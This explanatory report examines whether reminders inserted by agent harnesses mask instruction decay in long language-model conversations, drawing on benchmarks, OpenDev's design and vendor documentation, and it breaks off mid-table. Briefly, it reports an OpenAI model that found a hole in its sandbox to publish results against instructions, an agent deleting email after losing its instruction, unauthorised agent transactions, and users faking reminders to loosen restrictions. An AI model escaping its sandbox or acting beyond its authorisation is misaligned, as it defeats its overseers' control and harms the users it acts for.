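# Do reminders in the prompt hide unsolved instruction decay in language models?

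## How instructions lose force in long conversations, and what a reminder does

A large language model produces each reply from its context, the text that includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any files or results added by software. An instruction at the start of the context normally stays there as the conversation grows, but its effect on the replies often shrinks. To counter this, many products use software that repeats the instruction, or a short reference to it, during the conversation. People disagree about whether these reminders fix a weakness or hide it.

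Coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands, can stop following an instruction during a long session. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the design of an agent named OpenDev, gives the example of an agent instructed to run the tests after every edit. It does so for the first few turns. Twenty tool calls later, with file contents, search results and command output filling the context, it edits a file without running the tests, even though the rule is still in the context and nobody has withdrawn it. This is an illustration, not a logged session, but OpenDev's developers report consistently seeing this kind of failure in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

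Such a lapse is easy to miss because the finished code may look the same either way. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) is a benchmark that checks whether coding agents follow the written policies of software projects. In runs that produced working code, about half of the violations showed up only in the record of the agent's actions. One example is committing a change without first running the test suite.

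The rule about tests sits in the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer places at the start of the context before the user speaks. The *harness* is the software that assembles the context and runs the tools. When the model issues a command to run the tests, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context. *Adherence* is how often the model follows a standing instruction, as a share of the times the instruction applies. *Instruction decay* is the fall in adherence as the context after the instruction grows, even though the instruction is still in the context. For example, if an agent runs the tests after nine of its first ten edits but only four of the next ten, its adherence has fallen from 90% to 40%.

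### When the instruction is really gone

The last condition in that definition matters because instructions can also disappear from the context. Every model has a context limit, and a long session can reach it. The harness may then cut off the oldest text (truncation) or have the model summarise the session and continue from the summary (compaction), and either can remove an instruction entirely.

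*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how often compaction loses instructions when an agent rebuilds a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The rules appeared only in the first user message. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, who had asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her large inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting her mail.

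Yue's agent and the coding agent look alike from the outside, since each followed its instruction for a while and then stopped. But training cannot make a model follow a rule that is no longer in its context, and restating the rule then supplies missing information. Where the rule was written also matters. The harness that Salle and colleagues used puts the system prompt back into the new context beside the summary, so a rule in the system prompt survives compaction, while a rule that the user typed survives only if the summary repeats it.

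A model whose instructions have decayed can often still recite the rule it is breaking. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints and had a scripted user press for improvements over six turns. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a side copy of the conversation. The last restatements before the final proposal were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many of the proposals stretched or broke the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement but a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. These exact rates are not very reliable, because a second judge model gave higher rates for every model and the first classed most of the failures as stretching the constraints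 rather than breaking them. Both judges still found a gap between reciting a constraint and applying it.

### Measuring the decay

To measure decay, an experimenter has to keep the test the same while the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this without human judges in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One plays the user and the other is the agent under test, whose system prompt might be "Always reply in French." After the conversation ends, the experimenters go back to each round and replace the simulated user's message with a fixed probe question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" The agent answers it with the earlier rounds as context. A short program scores the answer between 0 and 1, which for the French prompt is a language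 detector's confidence that the text is French.

The probe is identical in every round and never enters the conversation, so a falling score reflects the text that has come between the instruction and the probe. Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, each with a probe and a scoring program, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. Each conversation used a random pair of prompts, one for the model and one for the simulated user. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the simulated user's. The score of gpt-3.5-turbo-16k declined less but still fell by about 10%. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was declining attention to early text.

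Both models are now several generations old, and eight rounds is a short conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from 50-turn dialogues. Simulated users ask everyday questions suited to an invented persona and impose constraints taken from real chat logs, such as "Don't use the word 'and'" or "Talk in 3rd person". The researchers excluded constraints that models tend to satisfy unprompted. Another language model judges every reply, and a turn counts as a success only if the reply meets all the constraints then in force. Of the eleven models tested, ten have downloadable weights. The eleventh, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did best overall.

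In their summary, Canaverde and colleagues report that accuracy falls by more than 11% from the first turn to the last with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several at once. The first figure understates the typical loss, because their detailed results show that it is close to the best model's loss, while the average across all eleven models was 26 percentage points.

| Constraints in force | Change from turn 1 to turn 50, average of 11 models (points) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (points) |
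|---|---|---|
| One, given in the first turn | −26 | −10.5 |
| Three, given in the first turn | −38 | −24 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | −23 | −11.5 |
| One at first, then two more at ten-turn intervals | −65 | −40 |
| Added or replaced at random | −27 | −9 |

The spread between models is wide. With a single constraint GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points and Gemma3-4B lost 54.5.

Some of the larger numbers partly reflect the scoring. Suppose a model follows each of three constraints independently, 95% of the time at the start and 80% at the end. The share of replies that meet all three then falls by about 35 points, from 86% to 51%, although adherence to each constraint falls by only 15 points. The 65-point figure also reflects a change in the test, from one constraint in the first turn to three in the last. Even so, accuracy in those conversations dropped when a new constraint arrived, although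 every message that introduced one also told the model to keep the earlier ones.

Some of the measured loss could come from truncation. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the software dropped the oldest turns, and in the single-constraint dialogues the oldest turn contains the rule. Truncation cannot explain Gemini's losses, because its context holds more than a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and its single-constraint conversations averaged about 34,000. It also cannot easily explain the average loss of 27 points in the random regime, where the constraints in force were never more than 15 turns old. So SEQUOR shows decay in the strict sense, though for some of the smaller models the single-constraint figure may include cases where the rule had been dropped from the context.

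Perhaps the most informative result is that average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time a new constraint replaced an old one, even forty turns into the conversation. These models can therefore follow a new instruction late in a long context about as well as they can at the start. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, which suggests that the text already in the context still interferes with the new instruction. A replacement differs from a reminder because it cancels the old rule and introduces a different one, but the result does show why placing a rule near the end of the context might help.

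Some stronger models decline too, at least in small samples. In a pilot of 40 scenarios, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tracked a related measure, how well models retain what earlier turns established. Between turn 12 and turn 50, retention fell from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

Adherence also seems to depend on what the user asks for, not just on the number of turns. In Kruthof's experiment, constraint adherence averaged 3.77 on a scale of 0 to 4 when the model answered once, 3.66 after six turns in which the user only said "Continue", and 3.45 after six turns in which the user demanded more novelty and more components. Most of the drop to 3.45 seems to come from those demands, though the comparison is rough because the judging differed slightly between conditions.

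### Decay within an agent's session

Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent works through one job by itself, and most of the accumulated text comes from its own edits and tool results. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied this setting in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. McMillan added a rule to the configuration file, a plain-text list of standing rules that the agent reads when a session starts. The rule told the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", which a program can check for. Without the file, the agents never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in roughly 60% to 68% of functions, depending on how McMillan had laid out the file.

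Most of the study concerns that layout. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom, split the material across several files and added a second file that contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect, but the statistics support there being no effect only for length and contradiction, and only within the range tested.

The odds that the agent complied were about 5.6% lower with each additional function in a session. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 69% ten functions later.

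This is weaker support for decay than it may look. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it. The decline also depended on the task. The agents showed no overall trend when they added a login system, a mild fall when they reworked a sidebar, and a steep one when they built an analytics page. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and afterwards the agent still complied 55% of the time. This early, intermittent failure does not much resemble obeying for a long stretch and then stopping. But the averages hide some severe falls. In the analytics task, compliance in component files, which define the reusable parts of a page, dropped from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth on.

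McMillan also leaves open whether any of these findings apply to more demanding rules. His example of such a rule, running the test suite before reporting completion, is close to the coding agent case above. For now, there is less evidence of decay within a single agent session than in chat.

In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn coding, agents' adherence to rules in a project's policy files fell much less from turn to turn than their adherence to rules in the user's messages. The benchmark tested eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the models generally followed instructions better in Claude Code. An agent's adherence score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, which can insert reminders.

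### What a reminder changes

A *reminder* is text that software inserts later in the context to restate or point back to an earlier instruction. For the coding agent, it could be a one-line note after an edit that the tests have not run since the last change. A reminder that repeats the original instruction in full is a *reinjection*. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 by placing the whole system prompt again before a random share of the user's messages. OpenDev's harness instead sends short messages when the agent tends to go wrong.

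Both sorts of reminder change only the text in the context, putting the rule, or a pointer to it, near the end. The model's weights, the numbers that training set, stay the same.

So one model can have two quite different adherence figures. In the *bare condition*, the tester gives the instruction once with no reminder, as in SEQUOR's single-constraint dialogues. In the *deployed condition*, the model runs with the reminders its product uses, as the coding agent would with the line about untested edits switched on. Researchers seldom have a product's own reminders, but they can approximate the two conditions. For example, *DIAL* (2026), a paper on methods for steering a model's replies towards a chosen concept, includes some conversations that specify the concept only in the first turn and others that restate it in every turn.

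The *reminder gap* is this report's term for adherence in the deployed condition minus adherence in the bare condition, on the same conversations. If the coding agent runs the tests after 30 of 50 edits without reminders and after 45 of 50 with them, the gap is 90% minus 60%, or 30 points. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while formatting requirements accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share the models met by 22.3 points on average. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because a model at 95% in both conditions has the same gap as a model at 40% in both.

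*Masking* is using results obtained with reminders to draw a conclusion about the model's own adherence. An example is concluding from the coding agent's 90% that the model keeps its instructions over long sessions, when it scored 60% without reminders. The error is in the inference, since the reminder did what its designers wanted and the tests ran.

Two questions are therefore in dispute, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether a reminder repairs the decay or only improves adherence for a while, leaving the model as prone to decay as before. The second is what results obtained with reminders show about the product that used them and about the model inside it. A developer can consider reminders good engineering without crediting the model for the resulting score.

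## The case for reminders as sound engineering

Developers who defend reminders start from what their users rely on. Someone who uses a coding agent wants the tests to run after every edit, and gains nothing from knowing whether the model followed the rule unaided or the harness repeated it. These developers therefore judge the whole product rather than the model alone. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* takes this position when it calls OpenDev a compound AI system, one that combines several models, tools and ordinary programs instead of relying on one call to one model.

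Engineers have long built reliable systems out of parts that fail. A server that keeps every file on two disks loses data only if the second disk fails before someone replaces the first, so its owner can use ordinary disks. Defenders of reminders treat instruction decay the same way. The model will sometimes miss a rule in a long session, so they add a second mechanism that repeats the rule or catches the miss.

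They also argue that reminders are practical. Many companies that build on language models rent them from another company and cannot change the weights, but they can change the context. A developer who notices that an agent keeps stopping halfway through its work can add a two-sentence reminder to the product within minutes, and delete it if it causes trouble. Retraining takes far longer, and nobody can read the new weights to see what else has changed. OpenDev's developers keep all their reminder text in plain files outside the source code, so anyone on the team can check or edit it.

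### How OpenDev's reminders work

OpenDev at first put all of its guidance in the system prompt. In sessions of more than 30 tool calls, its agents reliably stopped early, read file after file without acting, or gave up after an error. The developers thought that reinjecting the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens on instructions the agent didn't need at that moment, so they chose short reminders triggered by events.

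Eight detectors examine the conversation after each round of tool calls, just before the harness calls the model again. They look for these situations:

- A tool call failed and the agent did not retry it.
- The agent has read files or searched five or more times in a row.
- The agent is trying again to use a tool after a refusal of permission.
- The agent reports that it has finished, but its to-do list still has open items.
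- The agent keeps working although every item is done.
- The user approved a plan and the agent has not acted on it.
- A subagent (a separate agent that handles a subtask) has returned results that the main agent has not used.
- The agent ended its work with an empty message.

Suppose the agent has completed two of its three tasks and reports that it is done. The harness detects the open item and fills in a reminder template with details such as the number of unfinished items and the list itself. It then checks a counter, because this reminder may fire at most twice. If the limit hasn't been reached, the harness adds the reminder to the end of the context as a user message and calls the model. The model then produces its next step with the reminder as the most recent text in its context. If it reports completion again, it gets one more reminder, and after that the harness treats the work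 as finished.

Error reminders fire at most three times per run of failures, and some others, such as the one about an approved plan, fire only once. The developers added these limits because some reminders in earlier versions fired at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to the reminder itself. They also report that the agent starts to ignore a reminder repeated on every turn, and that the repetition can lower compliance.

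Error reminders probably help partly by giving the agent new information, which would be useful even to a model with no instruction decay. The harness sorts each error into one of six types, including missing files, timeouts and edits that do not match the file, and each type has its own template. After a mismatched edit, the agent receives a message that the file has changed since it last read it, and that it should read the file again before retrying. An earlier version of the message contained only an instruction to try again, and the developers report that the specific versions substantially improved recovery. They describe reminders as reinforcing existing instructions without adding new ones, but a system prompt written before the session could not have specified which file had changed.

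The size of the benefit is unknown. OpenDev's developers write that the agent works without reminders but "works measurably better with them". Neither their account of the reminder system nor their discussion of its lessons gives that measurement or an ablation, which is a test that runs the same tasks with and without one component. The paper does give figures for other components. For example, trimming old tool results in stages cut the peak space they took up in the context by about 54%. A developer can get that figure by counting tokens, whereas measuring adherence to instructions takes many long sessions and a way to score them.

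OpenDev is good evidence of how people chose to respond after watching agents fail, but it cannot settle how well that response works. This report covers the controlled experiments on that question later.

### Reminders in chat products and agent frameworks

Reminders are also used outside coding agents. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes the 16 April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in its chat apps. The prompt lists six reminders and warnings that the model may receive when a classifier (a program that flags certain kinds of content) fires or some other condition holds. Most have names that suggest a subject, such as cyber_warning and ethics_reminder, but the long_conversation_reminder "exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message, and the prompt tells Claude to act on it if it is relevant and otherwise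 continue normally.

Users can exploit this arrangement by typing text that looks like a reminder. The prompt therefore states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions, and it instructs Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message that encourages it to act against its values.

Anthropic's later prompts still mention the reminder, in fewer words. It appears in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, and in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), both dated 9 November. The titles are in German and Indonesian because Anthropic translates its documentation, but the prompts are in English. According to all three, the reminder "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations".

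None of these passages gives the reminder's text, the conversation length that triggers it or its effect on adherence. They also cover only some of the prompts in use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions used in other chats. Some users have complained about the reminder's effect on Claude's behaviour, as discussed in a later section.

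Anthropic trains its own models and could change the weights, but it may use a reminder because that is faster. A change in training reaches users only when the company releases new weights, while a reminder also works on models already in use. Opus 4.7, for example, was still available in November 2026, when its own prompt described it as a model from an earlier generation.

Pydantic, the company behind the agent framework Pydantic AI, now offers a ready-made reminder component in its harness library for developers who build their own agents. Pydantic's *System Reminders* describes the component as a way to counter "instruction fade", another name for instruction decay. The developer writes the text and decides when it appears, for instance on every fifth call to the model, only when some condition holds, or no more than three times in a run. Another option points the model back to the user's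 first request before every call. A second model can also write the reminder from a condensed record of the session, by default on every tenth call.

By default, Pydantic includes a reminder in only one call to the model. According to the documentation, such a reminder "adds recency; it doesn't keep a rule in force". If the agent must follow an instruction several steps later, the developer can make the reminder permanent so that every later call includes it. Pydantic's example is an instruction to run the tests and report any failures before finishing, which is close to the rule that the coding agent in the previous section failed to follow.

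Model providers have begun to build support for reminders into their interfaces. Anthropic began letting developers insert system messages partway through a conversation on 28 May 2026, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a later addition, still in beta, for "per-turn reminders that shouldn't pile up". The model receives such a reminder for only one turn. After that, the reminder stays in the developer's record of the conversation, but Anthropic no longer charges for it.

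Developers disagree about whether to send reminders as user messages or system messages. OpenDev's developers report that models complied noticeably better with reminders sent as user messages, although they give no figures for this either. Pydantic sends reminders as system messages. Anthropic recommends system messages for rules that must hold even if the user asks for something else, because Claude gives the operator's instructions priority over the user's. Which form works better may depend on the model, and OpenDev's trials could easily predate the models that Anthropic trained to accept system messages mid-conversation.

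All this shows that developers keep running into instruction decay, or something they take for it. It is weaker evidence that reminders solve the problem, because neither Anthropic nor Pydantic gives adherence figures with these descriptions, and a reminder is so easy to add that a developer might do it on a hunch.

### What a reminder costs

Consider a reminder of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, added on every turn of a 50-turn session with one model call per turn. If the harness discards each copy after use, the model processes 50 × 300 = 15,000 extra tokens. If every copy stays in the history, the model processes one copy on the first turn, two on the second, and so on up to fifty on the last, for a total of 300 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 300 × 1,275 = 382,500 extra tokens.

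Most of those tokens can be cached. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of the context and charges much less to reuse it, as long as that part has not changed since the last call. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Build frontier agents on the Claude Platform* lists prices per million tokens of $4 for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it. The provider would charge the $5 rate once for the 15,000 tokens of new reminders and the $0.20 rate for the 367,500 repeated tokens.

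| What happens to each 300-token reminder | Reminder tokens read over 50 turns | Cost with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded after its turn | 15,000 | $0.06 |
| Kept in the history, with caching | 382,500 | about $0.15 |
| Kept in the history, without caching | 382,500 | $1.53 |

The middle figure applies only if calls are never more than five minutes apart, which is how long the cache lasts at these prices. After a longer gap, the user pays to write the whole history to the cache again, including the reminders.

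A reminder's position affects its cost more than its length does. If a developer adds one to the system prompt, at the front of a 100,000-token session, the cached text after it no longer matches, and the next call has to process nearly everything again. Writing 100,000 tokens to the cache costs $0.50, while reading them from it costs $0.02. One such edit costs about three times as much as all fifty cached reminders in the table. This is why Pydantic puts reminders at the end of the context, and why Anthropic tells developers to leave old ones in place instead of deleting them.

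The cost of a reminder rises in proportion to its length. Reinjecting a 10,000-token system prompt on each of the 50 turns would cost $2, even if the harness discarded each copy after use. A harness like OpenDev's, which sends a reminder only when a detector fires, might send five 300-token reminders in a session, or 1,500 tokens in total. Pydantic's model-written reminders are more expensive because each needs an extra call to a second model, and the agent has to wait while that model writes.

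Reminders that stay in the context also take up space. By the fiftieth turn, the copies fill 15,000 tokens, which is 1.5% of a one-million-token context but 7.5% of a 200,000-token one. So neither money nor space is much of an objection to short reminders.

### Whether the redundancy argument holds

The comparison with spare disks is harder to defend than the cost. A reminder helps only if it fires when the agent is about to miss the rule, or just has, and if the model then complies. Let *f* be the share of opportunities on which the agent would miss the rule without reminders, *d* the share of those misses that trigger a reminder in time, and *r* the share of triggered reminders that the model obeys. The share of misses that remain is

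*f* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

If the agent would miss the rule 40% of the time without reminders, reminders appear in 90% of those cases, and the agent follows 80% of them, it still misses the rule about 11% of the time. If reminders appear in only half of those cases, it misses the rule 24% of the time. This calculation assumes that reminders do no harm when the agent would have complied anyway.

OpenDev shows how *d* can be low. Its developers introduce the problem with an agent that stops running the tests after each edit, yet none of their eight detectors looks for an edit without a test run. That agent gets a reminder only if something else triggers one, such as an open to-do item for running the tests. Event detectors cover only the failures that developers thought of. Scheduled reminders avoid this problem, but they can come at the wrong time. Pydantic's default setting gives the model a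 reminder on every fifth call and leaves it without one on the other four.

The value of *r* is just as uncertain. Two disks fail more or less independently, while the system prompt and the reminder both depend on the same model. Whatever made the model miss the rule may also make it miss the reminder, although the reminder has the advantage of being recent. Developers would have to measure *r* on sessions where the agent has already lapsed, since compliance in easy cases is weak evidence of its value. OpenDev's limits also mean that its harness stops responding to the most persistent lapses.

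Some models may disregard a reminder because of its position. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. Anthropic warns that, as a result, either model may treat a system message right after a tool's output as untrusted and fail to act on it. Agent harnesses normally put their reminders there, and Anthropic still recommends that placement.

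OpenDev's safety design fits the redundancy argument better than its reminders do. It has five layers, and most of them are code that works whatever the model does. In planning mode, for example, the harness gives the agent no tool that can change files. Users can also add scripts that block a command before it runs. By this standard, code should enforce any rule it can. The harness could, for instance, run the tests itself after every edit.

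Reminders are most useful where a program can detect a lapse but only the model can correct it. For example, the harness can count the open items on a to-do list but cannot complete them. When an instruction concerns tone or judgement, a program often cannot detect the lapse, so the developer has to send reminders on a schedule without knowing how often the model needs them.

That leaves *f*, the failure rate of the underlying part. The owner of the server with two disks gets an alert when one breaks. But when a reminder works, the user sees nothing wrong, and neither does the developer unless the harness keeps a record. Pydantic's component can report every reminder it sends. If the reminders respond to lapses, these reports give a rough count of how often the agent goes wrong in real use. The count tends to be too low because it omits lapses that no detector caught and lapses that earlier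 reminders prevented. For scheduled reminders, the reports show only that the reminders were sent on schedule.

The failure rate matters most when the model changes. OpenDev lets users choose a model for each part of its work and switch models by changing the configuration, but models differ greatly in how fast they lose instructions, as the 50-turn dialogues in the previous section showed. With the same reminders as before (*d* of 90% and *r* of 80%), a model that misses the rule 10% of the time without help would miss it about 3% of the time, while one that misses it 60% of the time without help would miss it about 17% of the time. In practice, *r* would probably change with the model too.

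OpenDev's developers set their limits by studying how their agents failed. But limits that suit one model's failures may not suit another's, and a user who switches models has no measurement of the difference. Defenders of reminders can accept this and keep their view, because running the same sessions with and without reminders whenever the model changes would provide that measurement.

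## The case that reminders hide a weakness

Critics can accept that reminders raise adherence. They object that the model still loses its instructions as the context grows, and that reminders make this loss harder to see and easier to leave unfixed.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) comes close to stating this position. Models did worse when a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece over several messages than when they got the whole task at once. Repeating what the user had already written, either in every message or only in an extra message at the end, recovered part of the loss. Repeating everything at the end worked better, but a real harness can't do this because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. The paper concludes that models should support multi-turn conversation natively instead of relying on an agent framework to handle it.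 Its tasks test something broader than instruction decay, since the model has to start before the user has given all the requirements.

The argument below against reminders combines points from several people, because no single author makes it in full. Its fourth premise is this report's own reconstruction.

1. **Coverage.** A reminder restores only the instructions that its designer foresaw.
2. **Silent dependence.** The same model may run elsewhere without the reminders, and nothing announces their absence.
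3. **Inference.** Buyers and evaluators take good behaviour in the product for a property of the model.
4. **Incentive.** A cheap patch lowers the pressure to fix the cause.

If all four premises hold, reminders leave the decay in place, lead people to underestimate it, and delay its repair. The incentive premise is needed only for the claim about delay, not for the claim that reminders hide a weakness.

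This argument assumes that text in the context doesn't change the model's tendencies. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, reports that if a developer bans the phrase "for now", the agent writes "in the interim" instead, and that over a long enough period the banned phrases return as well. The essay draws on experience and gives no measurements, and a habit of phrasing differs from a forgotten rule.

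### Rules that no designer foresaw

Developers write most reminders before the session starts, about rules they already know. If a user tells a coding agent in the third message to leave the payments folder alone, no prewritten reminder will mention that folder. The agent then has to follow the instruction without a reminder, even if the product has plenty of reminders about other rules.

Rules of this kind may also fade faster than a project's written policies, as they did in MTAC-IFBench, and they can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. To do so, it spent an hour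 finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access. OpenAI does not attribute this to instruction decay, and the conflict between the two instructions could explain it. But "post only to Slack" is a rule for one job, so a general reminder would not contain it.

Reminders that cover only some of the rules can also distort a test. In the previous section's example, reminders cut an agent's miss rate from 40% to about 11%. If they cover only half the rules in a session, the overall rate is about 26%, but a developer who tests only the rules in the system prompt, which the reminders cover, will measure about 11%.

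The best reply is that software can extract a user's rules and restate them. Pydantic lets developers supply a function that runs before every call to the model and can return a reminder, so a developer could use it to insert a running list of the user's rules. Pydantic's ready-made reminder that points back to the user's first request would miss a rule given in the third message, but its option to have a second model write the reminder might include that rule.

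*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, attributing the losses in tasks split across turns to a gap between what users express and what models understand. The researchers argue that larger models alone will not close this gap. In their system, one component compares past conversations and draws short guidelines from them. A second model uses these guidelines to rewrite the user's ambiguous messages as explicit instructions for the assistant. The researchers report that this significantly reduced the losses, but note that the simulated users in current benchmarks behave rather alike.

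Using a model to extract the user's rules answers much of the coverage premise, but coverage then depends on how well that model extracts them. In Salle and colleagues' study, summaries of real sessions were especially likely to lose this kind of rule. A model asked only to list the user's rules would probably do better than one writing a general summary, but a developer would still need to check how many rules it misses before treating coverage as solved.

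### Where the reminders stop

Reminders come from the harness, and the same model can run in many harnesses. A company that switches agent products, or calls the model directly through its API (the interface that programs use), may lose the reminders without changing the model. An agent that hands part of its work to a subagent may lose them too. In each case the replies look normal, so the first sign of trouble is a broken rule, which may not be visible in the finished work.

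A reminder may cover only part of an agent's work. On Vectara's platform for building agents, each reminder fires only during the step it is attached to, according to Vectara's *Reminders*. If a developer attaches a reminder about customer data to the step that collects a complaint, it won't fire during the step that issues a refund. Vectara justifies reminders by claiming that an instruction from turn 1 is "effectively invisible by turn 40". That is too strong as a general claim, because the losses in SEQUOR's 50-turn dialogues were only partial. But a developer who believes it has more reason to worry about the steps without reminders.

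Model developers also protect their own products with prompt text that other companies' products may lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes tests of whether the model deceives users about its work. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard developer prompt that all its own products use to discourage such deception. A company that builds on the API would presumably have to write a similar prompt itself. This prompt is a standing instruction rather than a reminder, but it creates the same dependence on added text.

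Defenders can reply that software always depends on its settings, and that engineers deal with this by documenting the dependence and testing for it. The dependence need not be hidden, since Vectara states where its reminders stop, and a developer who reads that can attach the rule to every step that needs it.

That answer works well for developers who control the whole product, but less well for users or downstream companies that never see the documentation. A note that only mentions the reminders also leaves out how much worse the model gets without them, which a company needs to know before it moves the model elsewhere.

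### Reading the product as the model

Outsiders often can't tell what the model contributes and what comes from the harness, the software around it. In *The Answer to the Harness Question*, Miessler (2026) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wavers between three beliefs, including that models do nearly all the work and that harnesses have real value of their own. Casado ends with "I have no idea which is right". He is talking about value in general, not how well models follow instructions, but a buyer comparing two agents faces the same difficulty.

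Chat products sometimes run a different model from the one the user chose. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. A reviewer who tests a chat model on a sensitive subject may therefore be grading a different model.

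The Astra system card shows how much the setup around the models can change a comparison between them. OpenAI gave four models computer tasks in simulated workplaces, with traps such as ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

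| Model | All misaligned outcomes, without policy | With policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With the policy, Terra makes unauthorised transactions in 4.6% of cases and Astra in 4.3%. Without it, Terra makes them in about a quarter of cases and Astra in about one in fifteen. Anyone who saw only the results with the policy would miss most of the difference between the two models. This shows how inferring a model's behaviour from that of a product built on it can go wrong, although the policy is not a reminder and the test does not measure decay.

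The best reply to this criticism is that OpenAI published both sets of figures. The company also runs its main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. Defenders can add that a buyer who wants a reliable product is right to judge the product rather than the model alone. A later section discusses whether tests should routinely report both conditions.

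It is unclear how often people make this mistake. One possible example is *Gemini System Prompt Issue Report*, in which a critic on Google's developer forum argues that Gemini neglects early instructions because its training rewarded solving the immediate problem but not checking the rules. The critic says that GPT was trained in a similar way and doesn't have the problem, and takes this as evidence that training could fix it. But the difference between the two products could come from their harnesses, and the critic is guessing about what Google rewarded.

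### Safety behaviour in long conversations

The argument matters most for safety. If a coding agent skips a test, someone can usually run it later, but a chatbot that starts giving dangerous answers to a suicidal user after hours of conversation can do irreversible harm.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly refer a user to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI did not publish how often this happens.

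Strictly, this is not instruction decay, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer such users to professional help. The behaviour therefore comes largely from the weights and doesn't depend on an instruction at the start of the context. This makes the admission awkward for critics of reminders as well as defenders. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* criticises the reminders that Anthropic adds to long chats with Claude and contrasts them with other AI systems whose safety constraints are part of the model's behaviour. But the behaviour OpenAI described was also built into the model, and it still weakened in long conversations, so training a rule into the weights does not guarantee that it will last.

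Two months later, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It built a new set of long conversations from real-world scenarios chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It also reported that the safety of its October version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations about self-harm or suicide.

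In 2026 OpenAI used a more demanding kind of test, which it describes in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). A simulated user tries to draw the model into unsafe answers, and the conversation develops in response to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for models released in August, gives these scores for the self-harm conversations:

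| Model in ChatGPT | Messages that complied |
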